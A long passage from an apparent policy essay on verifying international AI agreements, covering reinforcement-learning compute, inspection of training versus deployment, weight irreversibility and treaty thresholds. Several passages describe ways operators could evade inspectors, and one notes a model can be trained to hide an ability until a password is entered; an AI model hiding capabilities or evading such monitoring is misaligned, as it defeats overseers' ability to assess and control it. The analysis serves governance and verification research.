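Developers of the leading closed models seldom publish how much of their training compute goes to reinforcement learning, so the best figures come from more open developers and small experiments. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek's R1-Zero, from January 2025, used 100,000 chip-hours, or 3.75% of the model's pretraining compute. It also reports that OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold between o1 and o3, and that xAI made a similar increase between Grok-3 and Grok-4. If DeepSeek had increased its reinforcement learning compute tenfold without any more pretraining, reinforcement learning would have risen to about 27% of the total.

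For the final Olmo 3 reasoning model, the equivalent share was about 8% of chip-hours, including a small preference-learning stage. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) looked for the most efficient split in models with 50 million to 680 million weights, and found that the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28% as the compute budget grew. Frontier models are more than a thousand times larger, so the upward trend is more useful than the exact percentages.

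SemiAnalysis, a firm that studies the chip and AI industries, reports in *RL Environments and RL for Science* that OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o. If so, post-training produced 18 months of improvements, and inspectors who looked only at pretraining would have had no new run to inspect in that time.

The two-phase argument can account for this case, because its definition of frontier training includes the large post-training runs behind the most capable models. Cursor is harder to classify, because it does the same kind of work on another company's model. Its Composer models start from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5, so they are downstream modifications. Yet Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that 85% of that model's compute went into additional training and reinforcement learning.

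If the other 15% is Moonshot's original training, which Epoch AI estimates at 5.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, then Cursor's own contribution would be about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That would be almost six times the original and 17 times the EU's one-third threshold. At 20% utilisation, Cursor's training would occupy about 21,000 H100s for 90 days and draw about 30 MW. If the chips were all at one site, it would be large enough for satellites to find.

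Work on this scale can also add a lot of capability. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) compares the previous Composer model with its base, Kimi K2.5. Scores rose from 47.3% to 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a public test of work at a computer's command line, and from 36.0% to 61.3% on Cursor's own coding test. As reinforcement learning progressed, the model also solved more problems when given many attempts at each. In experiments by Yue, Chen and colleagues, by contrast, the original models did better than the trained ones when given enough attempts. Cursor chose the training tasks to match its product, so the gains may be narrower than the scores suggest.

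### What a monitor would see

Cursor's training job for Composer 2 used chips in three regions. A commercial provider, Fireworks AI, generated the rollouts on clusters in the United States and Europe, which needed no direct connection to the training cluster. After every training step, the trainer uploaded the weight changes to cloud storage, and each inference cluster downloaded them. For a model with about a trillion weights, these changes totaled only a few gigabytes.

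This arrangement avoids much of the bandwidth limit that Scher and Thiergart propose for pods of chips. Over a 100-megabit link, one exchange of gradients takes 18 hours, but sending five gigabytes of weight changes would take about seven minutes. Isolated pods could therefore generate rollouts for a trainer elsewhere, although the trainer would still need fast connections.

Workload classification also becomes harder, because the signs of training come from the trainer's chips. In the Olmo 3 runs, those chips drew only 130–220 watts each, while the chips generating rollouts drew about 600. Morrison and colleagues call the generating side "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". Commercial traffic has also come to look more like rollouts. A coding agent working for a customer does much the same computation as one being trained by reinforcement learning, and Quilici, Shan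 and Ibarra (2026) report in SemiAnalysis that long sessions by AI agents now dominate commercial traffic.

Inspectors with access to the network have more evidence. Machines generating rollouts receive new weights after every step, often answer the same problem several times, and send the results to a trainer. These machines can also use fewer methods to speed up generation. *What Broke & Why* (2026) explains that an ordinary service can use any method that makes answers faster at acceptable quality, but in training, a method that changes the model's choices can spoil the next step.

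Even frequent weight updates don't always distinguish training from deployment. Cursor also trains on its customers' sessions and releases an improved model several times a day. The customers' requests supply the rollouts, so the same computation is both deployment and training.

Large-scale reinforcement learning is therefore chemistry-like in scale, since few organisations have 20,000 chips to spare. On-site testing for it is biology-like, however, because most of the computation looks like lawfully serving a model to users. An agreement could count rollouts toward a run's declared compute no matter where the developer generates them. Inference providers such as Fireworks AI would then have to report which of their customers are training models.

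### One copy and millions of users

Barnett contrasts the 10,000 or 100,000 chips that may train a frontier model with the few that can run it. The number needed to run one copy depends mainly on memory. At one byte per weight, Kimi K2.5's 1.04 trillion weights take up 1.04 terabytes. Two standard servers, with eight H100s each, have a combined 1.28 terabytes of memory, so sixteen chips can hold a copy and leave some room for the text being processed. Training would therefore use roughly 600 times as many chips as running a copy at the lower of Barnett's figures, and 6,000 times as many at the higher.

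An inspector is very unlikely to find those 16 chips. They draw about 22 kilowatts, including cooling and other equipment, and make up about 0.001% of the computing power of Colossus 2. To rule out a single hidden copy, inspectors using compute accounting would have to explain 99.999% of that site's work. Running one copy is biology-like in almost every respect, including the minimum scale and the number of lawful users.

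The same ratio means that a developer with 100,000 chips can run about 6,000 copies, each of which can serve many people at once. Large services need at least that many. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) define an agent as one continuously running session of a model. They estimate that the chips produced over two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents using today's most capable models, or about 1.9 billion using a cheaper one. Running day and night, the more capable agents would work as many hours as 140 million to 700 million full-time employees. These estimates describe what the hardware could support, and demand may be lower.

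The capacity to run AI agents is growing faster than computing power. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026), Li compared a 4.6-fold rise in this capacity with a 2.6-fold rise in computing power. Each unit of computing power could therefore support about 1.8 times as many agents as a year earlier. Running a model depends heavily on how fast chips read memory, which a FLOP count doesn't measure. A treaty that limited a country's H100-equivalents would not firmly limit how many agents the country could run, so inspectors would need a separate measure for deployment.

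Mass deployment is easier to disperse than pretraining. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* models a service running on all of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips at the end of 2025, about 3.4 million of them, in racks of 72. That comes to roughly 47,000 racks. Each rack can answer requests without exchanging gradients with the others, so an operator could spread the racks over hundreds of buildings, many of them too small to recognise in satellite images.

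So far, operators run mass deployment at very large sites. The same chips are good at both training and deployment, and Stratechery gives the example of Anthropic's agreement to take all the computing capacity of the Colossus 1 data centre. Mass deployment is therefore chemistry-like in its scale and small number of major operators. It is mixed in other respects, because an inspector has to learn which model is running and may see customers' private requests in the process.

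### Verifying large-scale inference

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Baker and co-authors, covers AI development and deployment that use thousands of high-end chips for several months, including chips at many locations if one organisation controls them. It considers a rule that would let developers deploy a powerful model widely only after tests show that its risks to international security are manageable. Another rule would require a country that shares access to a model to prove that the answers come from that model.

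Baker and co-authors say that methods for verifying training "can be generalized" to large-scale inference. The operator declares which model it ran and records requests and answers. As with training, inspectors check these records by re-running samples and by compute accounting. If an operator secretly used a banned model for 5% of requests, and re-running a request always exposed the substitution, inspectors would have a 95% chance of catching it with 59 random checks. If the operator used the banned model for one request in a million, inspectors would need about three million checks for the same chance.

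Replicability is one of two complications the paper identifies for inference. The same model can give slightly different answers to the same request, because chips round numbers differently depending on how the software divides up the work. One changed token can then alter everything after it. Cursor had this problem when its training and inference systems ran the same weights. Kimi K2.5 sends each token through a selection of specialised parts, and tiny numerical differences led the two systems to select different parts. Cursor therefore recorded every selection during inference and reused all but the implausible ones in training. An operator could keep similar records for inspectors, although this would not remove every source of variation.

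Storage is the other complication, because inspectors need the original text of a request to repeat it. That text may include medical questions, company plans or military orders. Training data can be secret too, but the developer usually controls it, whereas a service holds confidential text from millions of customers. The operator would have to store the requests until inspectors chose a sample, then rerun the sample inside a secure system that reveals only the result.

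Checking only public products would be much simpler, but inspectors would miss a disinformation operation, a fleet of agents used for cyberattacks, or a company's internal research. A dishonest operator might also recognise the inspectors' requests and answer them with an approved model.

Small deployments mostly escape verification. Baker and co-authors suggest that security features built into chips, or devices that monitor the traffic between chips, might eventually cover them, for instance by encrypting the weights so that only monitored chips can read them. Power sensors are less promising because a small deployment fits within their margin of error, and staff may not reveal one because few people need to know about it. Baker and co-authors also concede that a small deployment may still be dangerous. A single copy of a model could help somebody design a weapon, though attacking thousands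 of companies at once would need many copies.

### Letting a model work longer

Inference scaling makes a model more capable by giving it more computation for each task. The model may reason for longer, make many attempts and choose the best, or divide a problem among several copies. Its weights stay the same, so inspectors have nothing to check under an agreement that covers only training.

On many tests, performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of tokens:

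score ≈ a + b × log₁₀(tokens)

Here a and b depend on the model and the test. Each tenfold increase in tokens adds about the same number of points to the score, so three such increases require a thousand times as much computation. The pattern holds only over a limited range because no score can exceed 100%.

More inference also cannot make up for every weakness in a model. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* agrees that, for tasks a model can already solve with enough inference, adding inference often seems more efficient than adding reinforcement learning. But further reinforcement learning can also enable a model to solve tasks that it could not have solved with any amount of inference. The gains from inference scaling therefore still depend on the model's training, which supports the weak reading of premise 4.

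Barnett suggests that dangerous amounts of inference scaling may be feasible only on large clusters that inspectors already monitor. This holds when somebody needs the answer quickly or has many tasks to do. A patient user can use fewer chips for longer, until the delay becomes impractical. Suppose a problem takes one minute on eight chips. The same chips could solve a version needing a thousand times as much computation in 17 hours, but a version needing a million times as much would take them almost two years. If the work divides evenly, 8,000 chips could solve that version in 17 hours.

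Inference scaling is therefore more like chemistry for urgent or repeated work and more like biology for a single slow project. It also weakens safety tests, because an evaluator who gives a model ten minutes per problem learns little about what it can do with a week. A certificate for the model would have to specify how much computation the evaluators allowed, and users of an open-weight model could exceed that amount without telling anyone.

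### Models that do AI research

A developer can also use its models inside the company to write training code, design experiments and analyse the results. Cursor, for example, uses earlier Composer models to set up the programming environments in which it trains new ones. OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently been doubling about every month, according to Emberson's *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. That pace can't last long, since a year of it would multiply usage by about 4,000.

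Barnett warns that a model able to automate AI research could bring rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone. Some ideas still need to be tested, which takes chips. Morrison and colleagues found that experiments, failed runs and other development work took 82% of the chip-hours behind Olmo 3, excluding the generation of training data. They cite an estimate by Denain and Wu that final training runs account for 10–23% of research and development computing at three major AI companies. A frontier company with a fleet of research agents would therefore probably also have thousands of chips running experiments, and many of those experiments would be smaller than any training threshold.

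Inspectors could see that many chips were busy but would struggle to tell what the agents were working on. An agent improving a training program and an agent improving a payroll program both read files, write code and run tests. To tell them apart, inspectors would have to read the code and the instructions, which may contain the company's most valuable ideas. The system also has no outside customers whose bills or complaints might reveal a change in its use.

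Large post-training runs and mass deployment resemble chemistry in scale, at least at the leading companies, but they resemble biology in the problems of definition, testing and secrets. Barnett describes two ways to monitor inference once dangerous models exist. Inspectors can look for banned work, including AI research, or check that chips run only approved models. The second check requires less information about the research itself, but it helps only if regulators have correctly judged which models can automate AI research.

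### Restating premise 3 by scale

The table sorts these activities by the amount of computing they use and by whether they change the model.

| | A few chips to a few hundred | Thousands of chips for months |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the weights | Most fine-tuning and distillation | Pretraining and large-scale reinforcement learning |
| Leaves the weights alone | One private copy, or one hard problem solved slowly | A mass service or a large fleet of research agents |

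Premise 3 puts everything except frontier training in one category, but inspectors' ability to find and measure the computing depends mainly on how much of it the work needs. The premise should therefore be restated: at any stage of a model's life, AI work that needs only a few chips is widespread and generic, while work that needs thousands of chips for months is open to inspection.

Some training runs fall between the two columns. Three thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% utilisation can perform about 10²⁵ FLOP, enough to count as large under Baker and co-authors' definition, but they draw only about 4 MW, too little for satellites to detect reliably. Inspectors would have to find such a site through chip records or intelligence. Baker and co-authors suggest that an agreement might sensibly start at hundreds of thousands of chips, which would make inspection easier but leave more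 activity uncovered.

The stage of a model's life still matters for verification. Pretraining depends on fast connections between chips, while operators can generate rollouts and serve customers from many sites. A limit on training can simply cap the amount of computation, but most rules on deployment also depend on which model is running or what people use it for. Inspectors can therefore check large-scale inference, but they usually need more access than they would to check the size of a training run.

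## Which phase an agreement's verification can rest on

Training is the more convenient phase to verify, but premise 5 is the stronger claim that verification must rest on training. The best support for this claim comes from what a training run leaves behind.

### A file that nobody can take back

When Syria gave up its declared chemical weapons, OPCW staff could supervise their destruction, which was irreversible. A government that promises to delete a model can't offer similar proof that the model is gone, because someone may have copied the weights first. Copying a terabyte of weights takes about 13 minutes over a 10-gigabit link, an ordinary speed inside a data centre.

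Barnett explains that training itself also produces many copies of the weights. Developers typically run instances on many chips and save intermediate versions, called checkpoints, throughout the run. Even if tamper-proof equipment logged everything, somebody might still recover the weights from signals that leak out of the hardware, and this would be far easier for the developer than for an outsider. A state could therefore delete every copy and still have no way to convince a rival that it had done so. Barnett calls verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

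If the model is dangerous, inspectors then have much more to watch. Sixteen H100s can hold a model with a trillion weights, so governments would have to find and monitor even small clusters. Barnett suggests, at a minimum, monitoring the developer's inference and watching for weights leaving its sites, but somebody may have copied the weights before monitoring began. If the weights leak to a small group, the authorities might stop further spread but could hardly verify that they had succeeded.

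Barnett lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. Four are reversible. For example, a government that refuses international inspection this year can accept it next year. Five are almost impossible to reverse, and three of those concern dangerous models: training one, releasing its weights, and releasing one that can copy itself and keep running without human help. The other two are better algorithms and new ways of building AI.

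All this is a good reason to stop a dangerous training run, but a weaker reason to inspect one. If inspectors confirm the size of a run and then let it finish, the file still exists. In Daley's reference case, where each side only declares its large runs, neither gets the right to stop the other's. An agreement has to include that right to prevent irreversible harm, and inspectors would have to use it early, because anyone can copy a checkpoint from halfway through a run.

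The speed of the largest sites makes this harder. *Verification for International AI Governance*, by Harack, Trager and colleagues, describes a way to make the decision before training starts, called greenlighting. The developer submits a training plan, containing the data, algorithms and settings, to a secure facility that both sides trust. If the plan complies with the agreement, the facility issues a licence that unlocks the chips for that run. Some Intel processors already use a form of licensing. But a government with time and money would try to break the lock, and Harack and colleagues think it is very difficult to make chips tamper-resistant against such an opponent.

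### Matching aims to phases

Even a perfect system for inspecting training would not affect models that are already public. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and notes that many of them have open weights. A training agreement therefore depends heavily on Barnett's judgement that none of them is catastrophically dangerous yet. The open-weight model GLM-5.3, which turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks in October 2026, would remain available to everyone.

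Training inspections also reveal little about how people use a permitted model. Harack and colleagues give the example of a model that finds weaknesses in software. A security firm may use it to repair a bank's systems, and a criminal may send the same requests and get the same answers to break into them. No rule about how the model is created can separate the two uses, because they differ in who is asking and why.

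Which phase to verify therefore depends on what the agreement is for. The table takes four possible aims.

| Aim | What inspectors would have to observe | Whether they can |
|---|---|---|
| Cap on capability | The compute in each run, and what the finished model can do | Compute: yes at declared sites, once the instruments are ready. Capability: only by testing a model that already exists |
| Advance warning of large runs | Plans filed before each run, and any undeclared work on the chips | Mostly, if inspectors stay on site. Hidden sites remain possible |
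| Keeping safeguards in place | Every copy of the model and every change to its weights | Only while the weights stay at a few controlled sites |
| Ban on certain uses | Which model is running, what people ask it and for what purpose | Partly at large services, hardly at all for private copies |

Verifying training works best for agreements meant to give advance warning. Inspectors only need to know that a large run is about to start, and a government that learns this can ask questions, prepare its defences or begin its own run. The warning should also cover large post-training runs, since these can add as much capability as a new pretraining run.

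A cap on capability is harder to verify, because compute is only a proxy for what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capability directly, but nobody can confidently predict it before training. Tests after training can be fooled, because a developer can train a model to hide an ability until the user enters a password. An inspector who has checked the training data and code has a better chance of catching this than one who sees only the finished model.

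To keep safeguards in place, inspectors have to monitor the model after training. Harack and colleagues consider fine-tuning nearly impossible to govern fully once the weights have spread widely. They describe two ways to avoid this problem. A developer could keep all copies at a few secured sites, where inspectors could check changes to the model much as they check its original training. Or developers could build models so resistant to fine-tuning that changing one takes about as much compute as pretraining a new one.

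Early experiments with resistant models have had some success. If the method worked against determined opponents, a model that was acceptable at the end of training would stay acceptable, which would make the strong reading of premise 4 true by design. But users could then not repair faults they found in the model, and testers could not use fine-tuning to bring out abilities the developer had hidden.

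Bans on particular uses are the hardest to verify. Harack and colleagues give four reasons deployment is harder to regulate than development. People use models in too many settings for one set of rules, and checking that use exposes private or secret information. A small amount of use may be enough to design a weapon, so inspectors would have to examine a large share of it. Most existing methods for proving that a model produced a given answer also take many times longer than producing the answer.

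Rules on weapons that contain AI are even harder to verify. An inspector might confirm that a drone carries an approved model, but the army can install a different one the next day. Harack and colleagues expect that even after five years of serious effort, such rules would be verifiable only to a limited degree.

Harack and colleagues also sketch an arrangement for armed forces that resembles the two-phase argument. Suppose two governments believe that developing AI shifts power between them but using it does not. They could do all their major development at large sites in known locations and run their military models in sealed shipping containers at secret ones. Each container would send continuous evidence that nobody had tampered with it and that its chips were only running models. If one side left the agreement, its training sites would be exposed to attack, but many of its containers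 would survive. This would reduce the temptation to strike first. Harack and colleagues call the container idea highly speculative. It also fails if models in the containers can do useful AI research, because using them would then shift power too.

### A treaty built on thresholds

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute offer the most detailed agreement whose verification rests on training. Barnett, who also works there, helped write the draft and bases the later analysis of irreversibility on it. The group wants to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely. They fear that it would otherwise lead to human extinction, and they accept that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty.

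The draft sets three limits on compute. It also requires any cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents to be in a facility that its government has declared and that inspectors monitor. The last column of the table is based on Scher and colleagues' assumption that 16 H100s do 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of peak speed.

| Threshold | What happens above it | Time to reach it on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP | Training needs approval and monitoring | 7.3 days |
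| 10²³ FLOP | The treaty bans post-training, including any further training of older models | 73 days |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | The treaty bans all training | 2 years |

The highest limit is about a third of the compute DeepSeek used for its V3 model, and one thirty-eighth of what Meta used to pretrain Llama 3.1 405B. Scher and colleagues chose it to leave a margin for error, since nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model. They cite the naval treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships, as a precedent for setting a limit below what states already have.

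Before training a new model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code, its data and an estimate of the compute. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only techniques on an approved list. A central technical body could pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. Inspectors could therefore stop a run, which they can't do in Daley's reference case, but they would also see far more of the developer's secrets.

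The draft also closes a loophole for developers using faster 8-bit arithmetic, who might otherwise count two 8-bit operations as one. Scher and colleagues would count the 16-bit equivalent or the actual number of operations, whichever is higher.

Their separate cap on post-training extends verification to downstream work, which the two-phase argument treats as beyond verification's reach. They accept that nobody can stop people from using models whose weights are already public, but consider it feasible to prevent large modifications. Making a released model much stronger takes far more computing than running it, which requires only a few chips.

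Cursor's work on Kimi K2.5, at an estimated 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would exceed the cap by a factor of 330. Training a student model once on the 100 billion tokens that MiniMax may have taken from Claude would use about 2 × 10²² FLOP, so the developer would need approval. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into a student with 32 billion weights took about 8 × 10²⁰ FLOP, too little to require reporting. The cap would prevent companies from rebuilding old models into much better ones, but anyone could still remove a model's safeguards or teach it a narrow skill.

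The post-training limit is also less secure than the ban on new training. An undeclared cluster of the largest permitted size would need two years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, which is impractically long, but it would exceed the post-training limit in under two and a half months. Scher and colleagues mention lowering the permitted size to eight H100-equivalents, but that would only double these times. Negotiators would also have to apply the limit to the total of successive runs on the same model, or a developer could split one large modification into several small ones.

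Small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues expect intelligence agencies to locate sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents, are unsure about sites with 1,000, and think sites with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that about a million chips are untraced, enough for more than 60,000 clusters of 16. Most of their owners presumably have no interest in illegal training, but inspectors would have to look for the few who do.

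The draft makes up for this with measures outside the data centre. It restricts research that would let developers train dangerous models with less compute, and calls for interviews with researchers and protection for whistleblowers. If inspectors can't tell what a declared cluster is doing, its owner has to switch the chips off. This rule would let the treaty start before better instruments exist, though some chips would sit idle.

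### Designs that also cover deployment

Harack and colleagues also want to verify the use of models in data centres. They assume that developers can spread training over many sites with little loss, that algorithms may improve quickly, and that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that future treaties may have to cover. They still conclude that states could verify detailed rules on data-centre computing, but only after about five years of serious effort. States would first have to install special verification hardware and build a data centre that both sides could check.

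For inference, they too rely on random checks of recorded exchanges, but add that the two sides could agree to delay the checks so that military requests are less sensitive by the time anyone examines them. A longer delay better protects the operator's secrets but also gives a cheat more time.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* also covers deployment on thousands of chips. It combines six layers of verification. Three are technical and use chip features, network traffic and physical signals such as power. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer could in principle verify compliance alone, so anyone cheating would have to defeat all six.

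The paper also weakens premise 5 by pointing out that inspectors have much the same job whatever the rule. They identify the models, data and code that somebody used and then test them. A government that has built the equipment to do this for large training runs has therefore done much of the work needed to check large-scale inference.

Choosing between these designs is partly a matter of scale. A limit of 16 chips covers many universities and small companies, while a limit of several thousand exempts them but misses more training. Setting this limit is much like setting tonnage thresholds under the CWC. As the threshold falls, there are more lawful users to check and each site looks less distinctive, so even training becomes more like biology.

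Training still has a special place in all of them. Scher and colleagues note that inspectors can more easily tell whether somebody is creating a new model than whether an existing one is doing dangerous work. In August 2025 they thought it wasn't obvious that existing models could speed up the creation of superintelligence much, and that inference therefore needed less attention. Those models' limits become harder to assume as AI companies hand more of their research to agents.

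Premise 5 is therefore right for one kind of agreement. An agreement meant to prevent a dangerous model from existing has to be verified during training, because later inspections cannot retrieve the model file. Verifying an agreement that controls how people use permitted models requires checking deployment, and only large-scale deployment can feasibly be checked.

### Distinguishable weapons and an AI cartel

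Some critics doubt that any of these designs could work between rivals. Vaynman and Volpe's theory places a technology in a "dead zone" when inspectors need more access than states can safely give. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), they apply the theory to AI as a whole and reject proposals for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Nuclear inspectors learn little about a country's conventional forces by visiting a power station, but AI inspectors would probably have to see algorithms, training data and plans for using the system.

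This is a convincing objection to rules that separate military from civilian AI. It applies less to a limit on training compute, because such a limit does not depend on a model's purpose. However, accounting for a site's other work could still expose secrets.

Vaynman and Volpe want governments to keep military systems distinguishable from civilian ones instead of limiting AI. They argue that states can choose to create such differences. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in similar ways. By the 1970s they were putting missiles in hardened underground silos, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. Each side made these choices for its own reasons, but observers could then tell missiles from space rockets.

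For AI, they propose a cartel of the leading states and companies. Its members might put cryptographic watermarks in military models, run them on special chips, develop them on isolated networks and require them to output explanations of their decisions that people can check. Regular audits would confirm that these features were present. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the same standards to buy its military technology, much as the Nuclear Suppliers Group attaches safeguards to nuclear exports.

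Companies would have commercial reasons to join. Armed forces are valuable customers and can insist on certified products. Firms may also accept rules to avoid exclusion from a market, as the American chemical industry did when it faced possible losses of $600 million a year outside the CWC. Governments can make compliance cheaper by providing enforcement that companies could not organise on their own, as customs agencies do for the international scheme that certifies diamonds.

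Inspectors can identify a military system by its watermark, but they can't assume that a system without one is civilian, because an army that wants to hide a capability could run an ordinary commercial model on ordinary chips. Vaynman and Volpe expect early standards to make such deception harder, as safeguards did for Iran's nuclear programme. But inspectors in Iran could look for nuclear material, while an army needs only a few chips to run a private copy of a model.

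Vaynman and Volpe add that the cartel can work only if a secret lead is short-lived and brings a limited advantage, and if the rules don't reveal company information that weakens a member's wider position. They also say that being first to build artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that matches or surpasses people at most economically valuable work, must not let a state eliminate its rivals. Scher and colleagues expect that being first to build superintelligence would let a state do this. If they are right, the incentive to cheat would be too strong for a cartel, and members would need something closer to the threshold treaty.

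### The category-error objection

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, object to counting and capping altogether. They call treating AI as a class of weapon a category error, because AI is a general-purpose capability and states compete over its industrial inputs, such as chips, factories, skilled people and energy. The same model can write a legal brief and then a phishing campaign with no change in any inventory that an inspector could examine. They disclose that Claude largely wrote the section containing this argument and that they edited it.

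The example is a strong argument against verifying bans on use, but a weaker one against a cap on training. The CWC also counts substances with peaceful uses throughout the economy, and their general usefulness alone has not made counting them a mistake. Verification depends more on whether the quantity inspectors count is a good guide to the danger. Training compute is a reasonable guide for the largest new models, but a poor one for distilled models and private copies of released models.

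Dodge and Hochberg also claim that chip-hours are not suited to inspections or ceilings. This claim is too strong for declared sites, although compute accounting methods are not yet ready for a treaty.

Their political objection is harder to answer. They expect American companies to obey an agreement because courts would enforce it, while China's government would ignore it and use the delay to catch up. Verification is meant to address this fear, but it only detects cheating. Dodge and Hochberg point out that other governments knew Germany was violating the Treaty of Versailles and did too little to stop it. An AI agreement would need consequences that its members were willing to impose before the violator had copied the model.

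Dodge and Hochberg would rather deny rivals the inputs to AI through export controls on chips, cloud access, software and expertise. Denial doesn't need the other side's consent, which is an advantage over a treaty. But it depends on tracking many of the same chips a treaty would, with less cooperation. Dodge and Hochberg cite a case in Singapore over servers that allegedly went to undisclosed destinations, and a Reuters review that found at least 11 Chinese organisations seeking restricted chips through cloud services. Denial also does not stop the leading country from training dangerous models itself, which is the main danger Scher and colleagues want to prevent.

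### Measures that need no inspectors

For most downstream work, states would have to rely on measures like those that support the BWC, such as national laws, professional norms and voluntary reports. These give other governments little proof of compliance, but they can reduce how often people misuse a technology.

Professional norms have worked in biology. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists agreed on voluntary guidelines for combining DNA from different organisms and ruled out some especially dangerous experiments. Scher and colleagues think similar norms could restrain AI research, since most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the most capable models. Fine-tuning a released model takes much less skill, so professional norms wouldn't reach many of the people who can do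 it.

National laws can reach more of them. A government could make it a crime to fine-tune a model for weapons work or to publish a version without its safeguards, and a prosecutor could use chat logs or purchase records as evidence afterward. The CWC already leaves small-scale chemical weapons largely to national law.

Duties on companies that host models or rent out chips look more useful, because these companies already hold relevant records. Barnett suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and steering those buyers towards cloud services. More fine-tuning would then run on machines whose owner knows the customer and can see how much computing each job uses. A law could require the owner to verify customers' identities, keep records of large jobs and report suspicious ones. Many AI companies already look for users who seek help with biological weapons, though Scher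 and colleagues are unsure how comprehensive that monitoring is.

Hosts could go further and refuse to run any model that regulators have not approved. Harack and colleagues find such a clear rule appealing, but doubt that it would be practical while so many people use open models. The rule would also require a way to recognise a model after someone had altered its weights. Websites that distribute weights could more easily remove a dangerous model on request, which would slow its spread but not affect copies already downloaded.

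These measures target private users and work only where a government wants them to. Better enforcement of Soviet law would not have exposed Biopreparat, the civilian front for the state's own biological weapons programme. A state that secretly fine-tunes a model for its own army would likewise exempt itself from its hosting rules. Other governments would have to find out through intelligence or a whistleblower.

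## How the balance shifts as training gets cheaper

Frontier training resembles the chemical industry mainly because it takes so much computing. But the computing needed for any given capability is falling, so training that needs a large data centre today may later need only a few servers. The two-phase argument doesn't account for change over time, so its conclusion could be right about this year's most capable models but wrong about equally capable models trained a few years later.

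### Technologies that changed zone

Some weapons technologies have become much easier or harder to verify over time. For this reason, Vaynman and Volpe split five of their 24 technologies (rockets, space technology, biotechnology, drones and firearms) into an earlier and a later period.

Limits on missiles became easier to verify over time. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a freeze on ballistic missiles. American satellites could see the main Soviet launch sites, but the Soviet military and space programmes used the same boosters and launch facilities. The United States therefore asked to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By 1971, after missiles and space rockets had begun to differ in design and deployment, American intelligence could easily tell them apart. In the arms talks of the 1970s the United States stopped demanding inspections, and the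 two sides agreed on limits. Vaynman and Volpe attribute the shift mostly to changes in the rockets themselves, and only a little to better satellites.

Agreements on space weapons became harder to verify over time. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 bans nuclear weapons in orbit but has no provisions for verifying this, because American officials trusted US intelligence to recognise an orbiting bomb. During the 1970s spacecraft became able to manoeuvre close to one another, and a craft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Armed forces and companies were also using satellites for many more purposes, so inspections would have exposed more secrets. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. In the first round, Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned systems, and the Americans struggled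 to find a way to prove it was harmless.

Biotechnology was hard to distinguish from weapons work both before and after 1953, but Vaynman and Volpe place it in the "dead zone" only after that year, because its civilian uses spread.

Drones are probably the closest precedent for AI. Vaynman and Volpe rate drones up to 2006 as little used in civilian life, with military models easy to distinguish from civilian ones. Commercial competition then made small drones cheap, civilian and military models came to look alike, and drones moved into the dead zone. Cheaper training could spread AI development in the same way.

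Rockets became easier to verify because governments chose to build and deploy them differently. Training gets cheaper without governments choosing it, because every developer wants to save money. The space case is a little more encouraging, because the 1967 ban is still in force even though agreeing on new limits became much harder within a few years. States might similarly keep an AI agreement that they signed while training was easy to see, but they would gradually lose the ability to check it.

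### How fast the compute requirement falls

Algorithmic progress means improvements in training methods that let a developer reach the same capability with less compute. In the chip formula, it lowers C. Barnett gives a published range of 3 to 60 for g, the factor by which the requirement falls each year. A capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP a year from now at the slow end, and 1.7 × 10²⁴ at the fast end.

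The range is this wide partly because researchers can measure progress in different ways. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, before any reinforcement learning. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Comparing the two models by loss would miss almost all of the progress that appears in their capability scores.

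The size of the test runs also affects the measured gain, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. Mixture of experts, a design that uses only part of a model's weights for each token, might make a run of 10²⁰ FLOP 1.1 times as efficient and a run of 10²⁵ FLOP four times as efficient. A university group testing it on small models would then report a much smaller gain than a frontier company testing it on large ones.

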